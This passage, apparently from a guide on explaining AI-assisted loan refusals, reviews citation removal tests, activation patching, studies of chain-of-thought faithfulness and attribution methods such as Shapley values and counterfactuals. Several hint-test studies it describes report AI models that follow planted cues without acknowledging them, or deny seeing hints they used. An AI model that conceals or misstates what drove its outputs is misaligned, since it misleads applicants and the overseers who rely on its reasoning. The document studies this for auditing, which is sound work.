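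Each *v* is 1 if its sentence is kept and 0 if it is removed. The weight *w* estimates how much that sentence raises the likelihood of the statement, and *b* is the score with every sentence removed. The method favours formulas in which most weights are zero, so that only a few sentences get credit. If a vendor does not reveal how likely each output was, the lender can count refusals over repeated runs instead, which takes longer.

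### When two passages contain the same fact

Suppose the overdrafts appear both in the bank statements and in a credit report. An auditor who removes one document at a time could get these results, again invented:

| Where the lender removed the overdrafts | Refusals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 19 |
| The bank statements only | 18 |
| The credit report only | 19 |
| Both | 3 |

The overdrafts made most of the difference, but either document was enough to reveal them, so removing one still left them visible in the other. Judging by the single removals, the auditor would wrongly conclude that the overdrafts did not matter.

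According to *The Deterministic Horizon*, a citation in a compliance decision is valid only if removing the cited paragraph changes the decision. That standard is too strict because it would reject both the bank statements and the credit report in the example.

Testing random combinations of passages reduces the problem because some combinations leave out both copies. An additive formula fitted to the four results above gives the bank statements a weight of 0.425 and the credit report 0.375. The weights add up to the full effect of 0.80, but a reader who saw only one of them would underestimate the effect of the overdrafts by about half. Yuan and colleagues found that such methods divide the weight between copies.

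This problem is common. Jain and Vedam examined 51 questions for which the search had found two supporting passages. In 13.7% of them, removing either passage alone left the answer correct, but removing both made it wrong. In Yuan and colleagues' sample of long documents, a required fact appeared more than once for 14 of the 26 questions about financial reports, often because one statement repeated a figure from another.

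Yuan and colleagues then hid parts of the documents from four models. When a copy of the official passage was available, 41–56% of correct answers stayed correct after the researchers hid the official passage, but not after they hid every copy they knew of. GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, kept 94% of its correct answers without the official passage and 53% without any of the known copies. It may have answered that 53% from memory, from clues elsewhere in the document, or from copies that nobody had found. Each model's result is based on only 25 to 32 questions, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

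The remedy is to remove every copy of a fact together. Software can help find them. In Yuan and colleagues' tests with three models, removing the copies that software detected had 78% of the effect of removing all the copies that annotators had marked. The lender should also search a loan file for the same fact expressed differently, because "overdrawn in five months" and a column of negative balances don't share any text.

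The combined results call for different conclusions:

| Result | What the lender can conclude |
|---|---|
| Removing one passage changes the recommendation | The assistant needed that passage, given the rest of the file |
| Only removing every copy changes it | The fact mattered, but the test cannot show which copy the assistant used |
| Removing every known copy changes nothing | The assistant did not need the fact from the file. It may have known it already, found an unnoticed copy, or had other sufficient reasons |
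| The recommendation changes between runs of the same file | The lender needs more runs before concluding anything |

It hardly matters to the applicant which copy the assistant used, because the letter has to name the overdrafts, not the document that revealed them. It would matter if the copies disagreed, for example if the bank had corrected its statements but the credit report still showed the old balances.

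### Looking inside the model

Removal tests treat the model as a sealed box. van Dort and Heuss opened one up, Llama-3.1-8B, in the study described earlier. Their method, activation patching, copied the model's internal numbers between a run with a relevant document and a run with an irrelevant one. The instructions told the model to add a citation only if it had used the document. For questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", the researchers measured whether the copied numbers made it more inclined to open a citation or to end the sentence, and expressed the result as a fraction:

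score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

Each term is the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence. A score of 0 means the copied numbers had no effect, and 1 means they fully restored the behaviour seen with the relevant document.

An early part of the model detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Swapping the internal numbers at "Uganda" in the question between the two runs was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was worded identically in both. Many other parts then contributed, and disrupting just one of them could remove over 60% of the citing behaviour, but no single part could produce a citation alone. The numbers at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, although one would expect them to be if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from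 there.

The researchers also adjusted the citations directly by changing the strength of parts of the model. Strengthening the relevant parts by a fifth restored over 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening other parts removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. These results fit their suggestion that the model cites and answers through partly separate processes.

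The evidence for separate processes is incomplete, though. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not check whether the two processes share parts. When they strengthened the same parts on harder questions with several documents, correct answers rose from 55% to 64%, which suggests some overlap. Fully correct citations rose too, but only from 0.1% to 2.4%. As noted earlier, results from one small model and simple questions may not apply to a lender's assistant.

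There is less evidence about the most capable models. The tests of GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol measured whether answers changed when passages were removed, not whether the models cited the passages that had influenced them. The planting tests used Command-R+ and models with seven billion parameters. Those results give a lender good reason to test a newer model, but the lender can't assume it would behave the same way.

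### Does someone checking a fact need a faithful citation?

When a reader checks a single fact against the cited passage, such as the end date in the earlier contract example, the reader does not need to know whether the passage influenced the answer. Demanding faithfulness would do harm if it led a system to hide a good source because the model had used another one. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a system that answers from memory should omit the citation or name its memory as the source. Naming the memory is honest, but the reader would be better off with a supporting passage as well, labelled as a check on the answer, not as its origin.

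The reply works only if readers check citations and do so properly. In Khan and Bhuyan's Joker example, the cited plot summary was for an episode that had nothing to do with the film, but a reader who searched it for "Heath Ledger" would have found the name. A citation that a model chose for its matching words is most likely to fool a reader who checks by looking for matching words.

A supporting passage can also be the wrong one to show. Suppose the search returns both the original contract and an amendment with a later end date. If the model has already chosen the original date, it will find a clause that supports it, and the citation will match the answer. The citation might even be faithful, because the model might really have relied on the outdated clause, but the reader would still need to see the amendment to know that the date had changed.

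A correct citation is not enough when someone has to rely on the system again. An organisation that approves an assistant for contract questions expects its answers to reflect any changes to the documents. An assistant that answers from memory and then finds a matching clause could cite correctly every time until someone amends a contract. The organisation can test for this by changing the end date in a copy of a contract and asking for the date again. If the assistant still gives the old date, its earlier correct citations are no reason to trust its next answer.

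## Asking the model to state its reasons

If a highlighted policy sentence doesn't explain a refusal, the lender can ask the assistant why it recommended one. Suppose the assistant replies, "The applicant started a new job four months ago, so their income is not yet stable." This is much better than the policy sentence alone because it names a fact about the applicant and connects it to the rule. If it is true, the lender could use it almost word for word in the refusal letter.

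When asked for its reasons, a model generates more text, and it can write a convincing reason whether or not that reason affected its recommendation. Researchers often overlook this. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated a model's written reasoning as a way to interpret the model.

### Reasoning, justifications and summaries

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model uses its earlier words as input when it produces each new one, so these steps can affect the answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write especially long chains.

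If the officer asks "Why?" after seeing the recommendation, the justification the model gives can't have influenced that recommendation. It may still be accurate, but the model could also have constructed it from the file and the recommendation, as anyone else could.

Several leading developers show users only a summary of the chain of thought. A summary can omit the one remark that mattered, so the lender should ask its vendor whether the officer sees the full text or a summary, and store the fullest version available.

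### The hint test

To find out whether a model states its real reasons, researchers need cases where they already know a real cause. The hint test creates them:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer.
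4. Count how often the stated reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is a simple fraction:

acknowledgement rate = switches where the reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

If a model switched 100 times and acknowledged the hint in 40 of those cases, the rate is 40%. In the other 60, a reader would see an argument for B with no mention of the professor.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Turpin and colleagues planted cues such as an answer attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the positions of the answers followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them.

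*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. But Anthropic's 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, still found low rates. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The reasoning chains that left out the hint were longer than the ones that acknowledged it, so a longer explanation isn't necessarily more faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases where reasoning models denied seeing any hints in a question while using them.

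### What the 2026 measurements found

Young ran the test on 12 reasoning models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as judge, found that their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

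The results also depended on the judging method. Young's alternative method searched the reasoning for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models. The table omits the sixth hint, which reordered the answer options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
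|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 36% | 69% |
| An expert believed this answer | 54% | 97% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 70% | 60% |
| The grading software expected this answer | 78% | 81% |
| Someone had found this answer through unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The two methods differ most on the hint about what a professor believes. A keyword search counts any mention of that belief, whereas the judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on it. An acknowledgement rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how acknowledgement was defined. Different definitions may also partly explain why Young found a rate of 75% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Anthropic's figure, although Young's hints were more explicit and the model may have changed in the meantime.

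Young also compared the chains of thought with the final answers. Keywords related to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information, though final answers may be too short to include it. Either way, an officer who saw only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

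A lender's assistant gets most of its information from documents, not from remarks in a question. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this difference affects how faithful a model's stated reasoning is. In one scenario, the model received a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with information about the user's political views. This information was either in the user's message or fetched by a software tool. It was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

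The researchers took the answers that matched the user's preference and counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to tailor the answer. For all 15 models, it did so less often when the information came through the tool than when it came in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. It also did so less often when the model had to infer the preference. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between the tool and the user's message for only seven of them.

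Some of these answers may have matched the preference by chance, and results about political views may not apply to overdrafts. But a loan file is also a collection of raw documents that software retrieves, so the lender should expect its assistant's reasoning to leave out some of what influenced it. The lender can run its own version of the hint test by adding a note such as "The branch manager expects a refusal" to copies of some files, then checking whether the recommendation changes and whether the stated reasons mention the note.

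The most recent models still follow hints without mentioning them. In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) planted wrong answers as hints in the metadata of science questions that each model could usually answer. They measured how often a model followed the hint without acknowledging it, and subtracted how often it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. Across 11 models, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. Some models normally reveal only a summary of their reasoning, and that summary could have left out some mentions of the hint.

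Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also reports unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts without them.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Stated reasoning can also describe a method the model did not use. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found an example in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model with parts that are easier to interpret and traced which parts led to an answer. They could then test their findings by changing the corresponding signals in the original model.

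Researchers asked Claude for the sum of 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. Inside the model, they found two calculations running side by side. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. That method is taught in schools and gives the right answer, but it isn't the one the researchers found the model using. They suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process. A loan assistant's training data probably also included many standard reasons for refusing a loan, so it could give one of them regardless of what produced its recommendation.

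But justifications written after the answer are sometimes right. The same researchers described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, and asked the model which other symptom to check for. It suggested visual disturbances, then explained that the case looked like pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found signals for pre-eclampsia inside the model before it answered. When they suppressed those signals, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, so its stated reason matched a real cause of its answer.

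A lender can't check its own assistant this way. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, says that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human effort to analyze; a loan file would be far longer.

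### Does reasoning reveal more when the task is hard?

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that results like these should not make us give up on written reasoning. In their view, a model can do only limited computation before it writes each word. It can settle on an answer to an easy task internally and then write any argument for it. But on a task that needs more computation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them, so the text should show part of the real process.

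Dhoot and colleagues tested this with hints that the model first had to decode. One hint gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with the letters numbered from A = 0. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, and 2 stands for answer C. For most models, the rate of following such hints without showing the calculation fell to about the rate of choosing the same answer with no hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the hints, but its reasoning almost always showed the calculation. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models were unable to decode the hints silently or were less willing to follow them after writing them out.

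METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found even stronger evidence for the argument. Its paper *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* examined 21,272 runs in which the model needed written reasoning to use a clue. Only three runs had reasoning that plausibly omitted both the main steps and any mention of the clue. METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often.

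METR's standard was also fairly relaxed. In an example METR invented, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7. This passes because the model shows the steps, even though it gives a false source for them. On a stricter standard that required the model to mention the clue, its reasoning was not reliable even when the clues were complex. Seeing the steps may be enough for someone watching for dangerous behaviour. The applicant also needs to know where the numbers came from, because they might come from a document containing a mistake.

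Another way to test the argument is to tamper with the reasoning. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct chains of thought, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. Google's Gemma-2-9B then reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on harder reasoning problems. So its written steps mattered little on the easier tasks and much more on the harder ones. Jia and Mu tested only small models, and they point out that the test shows whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the model's internal computation.

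A task can also be too hard for written reasoning to help. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had calculated the answer, but they found no evidence of a calculation inside the model. When they gave it a hint, it sometimes worked backwards from the hinted answer to write steps that led there. The argument therefore works best for tasks that a model can solve with written steps but not without them.

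Which tasks require written steps depends on the model. In the tests by Dhoot and colleagues, most models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but writing them raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. As models improve, they may need to write down less. So far, models often write out steps they don't need, but Dhoot and colleagues warn that training could put an end to this.

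By 2026, Anthropic had also reported that it lacked a reliable, dedicated test of how faithful its recent models' reasoning is.

A loan recommendation may well be an easy task in this sense. Counting overdrawn months in a long bank statement probably takes written steps, but a model could recommend refusal at once after reading a short summary of the file. The lender can test this by telling the assistant to give its recommendations without writing out any reasoning. If nearly all of them match the ones it gave with reasoning, it didn't need the written reasoning to reach them, and the lender has less ground for treating that reasoning as an explanation.

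### How to check a stated reason

The lender can't solve the problem by asking for more careful reasons. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step of its reasoning was necessary. The model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12, but a measure of how much the steps mattered to the answer rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%.

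Stated reasons are still worth reading. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that, for every model it evaluated, the model's explanations helped a second model predict its answers to related questions. A stated reason is therefore a good hypothesis about what mattered, and in a long loan file it helps the lender decide what to test first. The lender can test it like this:

1. **Turn the reason into a prediction.** If the new job led to the refusal, the assistant should recommend refusal less often for an applicant who has been in the job for six years.
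2. **Change the fact the reason names, and nothing else.** The new start date has to appear everywhere the old one did, including the employment contract, payslips and application form.
3. **Start again from the beginning.** Use the same model version, instructions and settings, but leave out the earlier recommendation and reasoning, since the model might simply repeat them.
4. **Run the original and the altered file several times each**, and count the refusals.
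5. **Report the reason only if refusals clearly fall.** If they don't, test another factor.

Suppose the assistant recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs of the original file, and in 18 of 20 when the file is changed to say the applicant has been in the job for six years. The stated reason, short time in the job, has then failed the test. The lender next tests the overdrafts, which the assistant did not mention, and refusals fall to 3 in 20 when they are removed. The refusal letter should name the overdrafts. If the lender had copied the assistant's stated reason, the applicant might have waited a year to build up time in the job while still going overdrawn.

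The officer can also ask the assistant for the smallest change to the file that would lead it to recommend approval, then make that change and run the edited file. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) measured how often the changes models proposed actually reversed their predictions. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in that rate. The officer should test any proposed change this way before sending it to an applicant.

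If the recommendation changes, the lender knows that the fact it altered affected this assistant's recommendation on this file, but not whether the assistant correctly explained how. For example, six years in a job may also suggest an older applicant, so the assistant might have responded to age instead of stability. The lender could check by changing the start date again while stating the applicant's age in both versions. The test also can't show that a reason is fair or lawful.

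If the recommendation does not change, the stated reason may still have played a part. Suppose the new job and the overdrafts were each enough for a refusal. Changing either one alone would make no difference, just as removing one of two passages with the same fact may make no difference. The lender should therefore also run a copy with both facts changed before concluding that neither mattered.

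The procedure also can't find an influence that nobody thinks to test. In the loan test described earlier, the model's stated reasons almost never included the effect of imperfect English, so a lender that tested only those reasons would probably have missed it. A lender should also change facts that ought to make no difference, such as the quality of the applicant's English, and check whether the recommendation stays the same.

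## Computing the reasons for a decision and writing them up

The tests so far rerun the assistant on altered files and count the refusals. If the recommendation comes from a scoring model, which gives the same file the same score every time, the lender can calculate the reasons instead of estimating them. It can do this in three ways:

- Feature attribution gives each input a number for how much it moved the score. It can show which facts mattered most, compared with some reference applicant.
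- A counterfactual shows a change that would have led to approval, but it may leave out some of the reasons for the refusal.
- A model simple enough to read directly needs no separate explanation, because people can follow its rules from the applicant's facts to the decision.

Suppose a small scoring model now makes the recommendation, and the language-model assistant only presents it, still highlighting "Applicants must have stable income". The scoring model uses only whether the account was overdrawn in more than two of the last six months and whether the applicant has been in the job for less than a year. Approval requires 580 points.

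| Problems in the file | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 620 | Approve |
| Short time in the job | 600 | Approve |
| Overdrafts | 560 | Refuse |
| Both, as in our applicant's file | 520 | Refuse |

### Dividing up the lost points

The applicant scores 100 points less than someone with neither problem. The overdrafts alone lower the score by 60 points, and the short time in the job alone lowers it by 20. The model subtracts the remaining 20 points only when both problems occur together.

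Shapley values are a way of dividing up such joint effects. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. The calculation adds the applicant's facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each fact does to the score. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply this formula to a model's predictions:

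φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the contribution of fact *i*, and *n* is the number of facts. The sum runs over every set *S* of the other facts, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of facts in *S*. The term f(S) is the score when the facts in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference applicant's. The part with the factorials is the share of all orders in which exactly the facts in *S* come before *i*. With two facts there are two orders, so each has a weight of one half.

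| Order | Effect of the overdrafts | Effect of the short time in the job |
|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts first | 560 − 620 = −60 | 520 − 560 = −40 |
| Short time in the job first | 520 − 600 = −80 | 600 − 620 = −20 |
| Average | −70 | −30 |

The two contributions add up to −100, the difference between 520 and 620. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They show that, among methods that explain a prediction by adding up contributions, only Shapley values have this property and two others. The first is that a missing fact gets a contribution of zero. The second is that if a model changes so that a fact adds at least as much as before, whatever the other facts are, its contribution does not fall.

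The overdrafts lost the applicant more than twice as many points as the new job did. The highlighted sentence would give a different impression, because a rule about stable income seems to be about the new job.

The applicant would recover 40 points by staying in the job longer, rather than 30, because they also have the overdrafts. The resulting score of 560 would still mean a refusal. The −30 is an average of this effect and the effect on someone who has no overdrafts.

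The contributions also don't show whether the model is right to count these facts. To assess that, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, separately measure how much a fact changes the risk of default once the rest of the file is known. In their example, the risk is 10% for people whose files are otherwise the same, and 20% once the lender also considers the applicant's credit card use, so the odds of default rise by a factor of 2.25. This measures how well the fact supports a refusal, but they note that it is not a reason for the decision, since the model may have given the fact more or less weight than it deserves.

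### Which applicant to compare with

Every contribution depends on the reference applicant. We compared our applicant with someone who had neither problem. If we compare them instead with a colleague who also changed jobs recently but has no overdrafts, the colleague scores 600, and the overdrafts account for the whole 80-point difference. The short time in the job contributes nothing, because both of them have it. Both calculations are correct, but the first explains why our applicant scored lower than someone with neither problem, and the second explains why they scored lower than the colleague.

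The choice of comparison group can even change which reason comes first. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated an applicant who had recently fallen seriously behind on payments and was using 53% of their available credit. Using the same model each time, they compared this applicant with two groups. The missed payments contributed most to the applicant's worse score in the comparison with a broad sample of people who had only just passed. The use of credit contributed most in the comparison with people who had passed despite a payment history closer to the applicant's, and who used 27% of their credit on average.

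In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed a version of the calculation for refusal letters. They replace missing facts with those of a fixed reference applicant, so the lender only has to run the model on combinations of the applicant's file and the reference file. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out that the Wells Fargo illustration uses a strong reference applicant, at a favourable 75th percentile on every factor. They argue for a reference applicant close to the passing score, because the letter should tell the applicant where they fell short of approval rather than where they fell short of an excellent borrower.

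The lender should choose its reference before it looks at any results. Otherwise it could try several and report whichever gave the least awkward reason.

Standard SHAP software, named after Lundberg and Lee's method, averages over many values for the missing facts and often assumes that they vary independently. This can produce applicants who could not exist, such as someone with a credit limit of 1,000 euros and a balance of 500 who is using 90% of their limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by always replacing the limit, the balance and the percentage together. The lender then gets one contribution for all three, but still has to work out whether to tell the applicant that the balance was too high or the limit too low.

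### When the most useful fact is missing from the list

A lender usually reports only the few facts with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues give an example in which this leaves out the most useful ones. A short credit history and heavy use of credit together raise the applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. (The score is the logarithm of the odds of default, so higher is worse.)

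| Factor | Shapley contribution | Fall in the risk score if only this factor improves |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |

A letter with two reasons would list the missed payments and the credit applications. But improving either of the other two factors would help the applicant more, and if the lender's record of their credit use were wrong, nothing in the letter would lead them to check it.

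Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. Suppose a model subtracts 100 points from anyone with a bankruptcy or an unpaid court debt, and an applicant has both. Correcting either one alone leaves the penalty in place, so each factor would appear to have no effect. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of a refusal letter are a reason not to rely on Shapley values alone, but do not determine what rule should replace them. A lender can calculate both columns and look closely at any applicant whose factors they rank differently.

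### Finding a change that would have led to approval

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed telling people what would have changed the decision, without describing how the model works. In the paper's example, a lender refused an applicant a loan because their income was £30,000, and would have approved it if their income had been £45,000.

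In our scoring model, the applicant would have scored 600 without the overdrafts, and the lender would have approved the loan. A longer time in the job would have raised the score only to 560, and the lender would still have refused. So the overdrafts made the difference between refusal and approval.

With only two facts, anyone can find this by looking at the four scores. For larger models, Wachter and colleagues turn it into an optimisation problem, in which a computer looks for the altered file *x′* that solves:

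minimise over *x′*, maximise over λ: λ × (f(*x′*) − *y′*)² + d(*x*, *x′*)

The applicant's real file is *x*, the altered file is *x′*, its score is f(*x′*), and the score the applicant needs is *y′*. The squared term penalises an altered file whose score misses the target, and d measures how much the file has changed. The computer raises λ, the weight on the penalty, until the altered file's score is close enough to the target. The formula penalises scores above the target as well as below it, but a lender would accept any score from 580 upwards and could penalise only a shortfall.

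The result depends heavily on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes after dividing each one by how much that fact typically varies:

d(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes months in a job comparable with overdrawn months. Suppose the MAD is 1 for overdrawn months and 32 for months in the job. Our applicant has five overdrawn months and four months in the job, so the possible changes are:

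| Change | Distance | New score | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve months in the job | 8/32 = 0.25 | 560 | No |
| Two overdrawn months | 3/1 = 3 | 600 | Yes |
| Both | 3.25 | 620 | Yes |

The shorter wait in the job is by far the smallest change, but it doesn't lead to approval, so the search returns two overdrawn months. Adding up absolute changes also tends to leave most facts unchanged, which makes the result easier to explain.

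A cruder distance can produce unrealistic results, as Wachter and colleagues showed. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance test score and race, then looked for changes to these facts that would give each student an average prediction. When they measured distance by squaring the changes, without adjusting for how much each fact varies, and allowed only valid values for race, one student needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the adjusted distance, the earlier grades stayed the same and the test scores were realistic.

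### What a counterfactual can hide

A decision usually has more than one valid counterfactual. Our applicant would also have been approved with one overdrawn month or none, and a larger model might have approved the applicant for a smaller loan or with a higher income. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals, since the smallest change may not be the most helpful. Offering only one also lets the lender choose which part of its model the applicant learns about.

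Some counterfactuals include a change that a person can't make. For the two Black students in the table of results, the adjusted search produced conditions for an average prediction such as "If your LSAT was 33.5, and you were 'white'". Such a statement is useless as advice, but it is evidence that the model's prediction depended on race. A lender should filter out such changes when it suggests what an applicant could do next, and keep them when it checks its own model. A counterfactual that doesn't mention race doesn't prove that race had no effect, as Wachter and colleagues point out, because each counterfactual covers only some of the facts that a decision depended on.

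Changing one fact can also change another. An applicant who moves to a new employer for a higher income, for example, would then have a short time in the job. Wachter and colleagues treat facts as independent, partly because this suits someone looking for errors, since a bank's mistake about an overdraft doesn't alter the date on an employment contract. The assumption suits advice less well, and they suggest calculating combined changes, such as a new income with a new career.

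Finally, a counterfactual is true only of the model that made the decision. Our applicant would need four months in credit to be sure of having no more than two overdrawn months in the last six. If the lender raised the passing score to 610 during those months, the applicant would do as the letter suggested, score 600 and be refused again. The lender can warn applicants about this, or promise to apply the old rules to anyone who reapplies within a set time.

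### Why attribution methods disagree

Shapley values are one form of feature attribution. LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of a file, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Gradient methods measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each input. These methods often produce different reasons for the same decision.

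Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods for explaining a model's decisions at work, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then compared six methods on several kinds of data. The methods disagreed more about 1,000 German loan applicants, described by 20 facts each, than about criminal defendants described by seven, and more about text than about either group. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods ranked fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words in the same position.

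In 86% of responses to a follow-up survey, practitioners either settled these conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found less disagreement in credit data, with SHAP and LIME sharing eight of their ten most important features for a credit-risk model. But they ranked the features differently, and LIME's top feature, owning a home, was eleventh in SHAP's ranking. Two lenders using the same model but different explanation methods could therefore put different reasons first in their letters.

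*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that we should expect much of this disagreement because the methods calculate different quantities. This is why our two results for the overdrafts, −70 and −80, differed. The paper recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, divide the file into the same features, and treat missing facts the same way. A method is unstable only if it puts the features in a different order when repeated with identical settings.

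This is a fair defence of the methods, but the lender still has to make the same choice. An applicant who is given one of two different reasons needs the lender to have a better basis for choosing it than the setting its software uses.

Measures of faithfulness can disagree too. Shanklin and colleagues describe one that keeps only the facts named in the explanation and checks whether they are enough to produce the result, and another that removes those facts and checks whether the result changes. They prove that the two measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. For our applicant, the measures agree. The overdrafts alone are enough for a refusal, with a score of 560, and without them the model approves the loan, with a score of 600. The short time in the job fails both checks. A lender can have some confidence in stating a reason that passes both. In the example of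 the bankruptcy and the court debt, each factor alone is enough for the penalty, but removing only one changes nothing, so the letter should name both.

Explanations can also disagree because they come from different models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared models that made the same prediction about the same person, on 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed on at least one of their three most important features. A lender therefore can't explain its model's refusals by analysing a simpler model that usually reaches the same decisions.

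### Models that people can read

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks lenders should avoid these problems by not using models that need a separate explanation. Our scoring model is one that doesn't. Its full rules are:

> Start with 620 points.
> Subtract 60 if the account was overdrawn in more than two of the last six months.
> Subtract 20 if the applicant has been in the job for less than a year.
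> Subtract another 20 if both are true.
> Approve the loan if at least 580 points remain.

The loan officer can check this by hand. The rules also show the joint penalty of 20 points, which does not appear separately when it is split between the contributions of −70 and −30.

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that an explanation produced separately from a model must be wrong somewhere, since one that matched the model completely could replace the model. If the explanation matches the model 90% of the time, a reader can't tell whether their case is in the other 10%. An explanation may also match the model's predictions while relying on facts the model didn't use. Her example is a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation based on race could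 match the model's predictions well, although the model never used race.

An accurate explanation can also give too little information. In an example from Rudin, an image program highlights almost the same parts of a picture as evidence that it contains a husky and as evidence that it contains a flute. The highlights show where the program found its evidence but not how it used that evidence, and the same is true of a highlighted policy sentence.

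Rudin argues that, contrary to the usual objection, simple models are not less accurate when the data consist of meaningful facts in a table, as most loan data do. In her work on failures in New York's electrical grid, the methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data, and being able to read the models helped her team find errors that mattered more than that difference. She also reports that a model with three rules, using only age and past crimes, predicts reoffending as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If people mistype 1% of those, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

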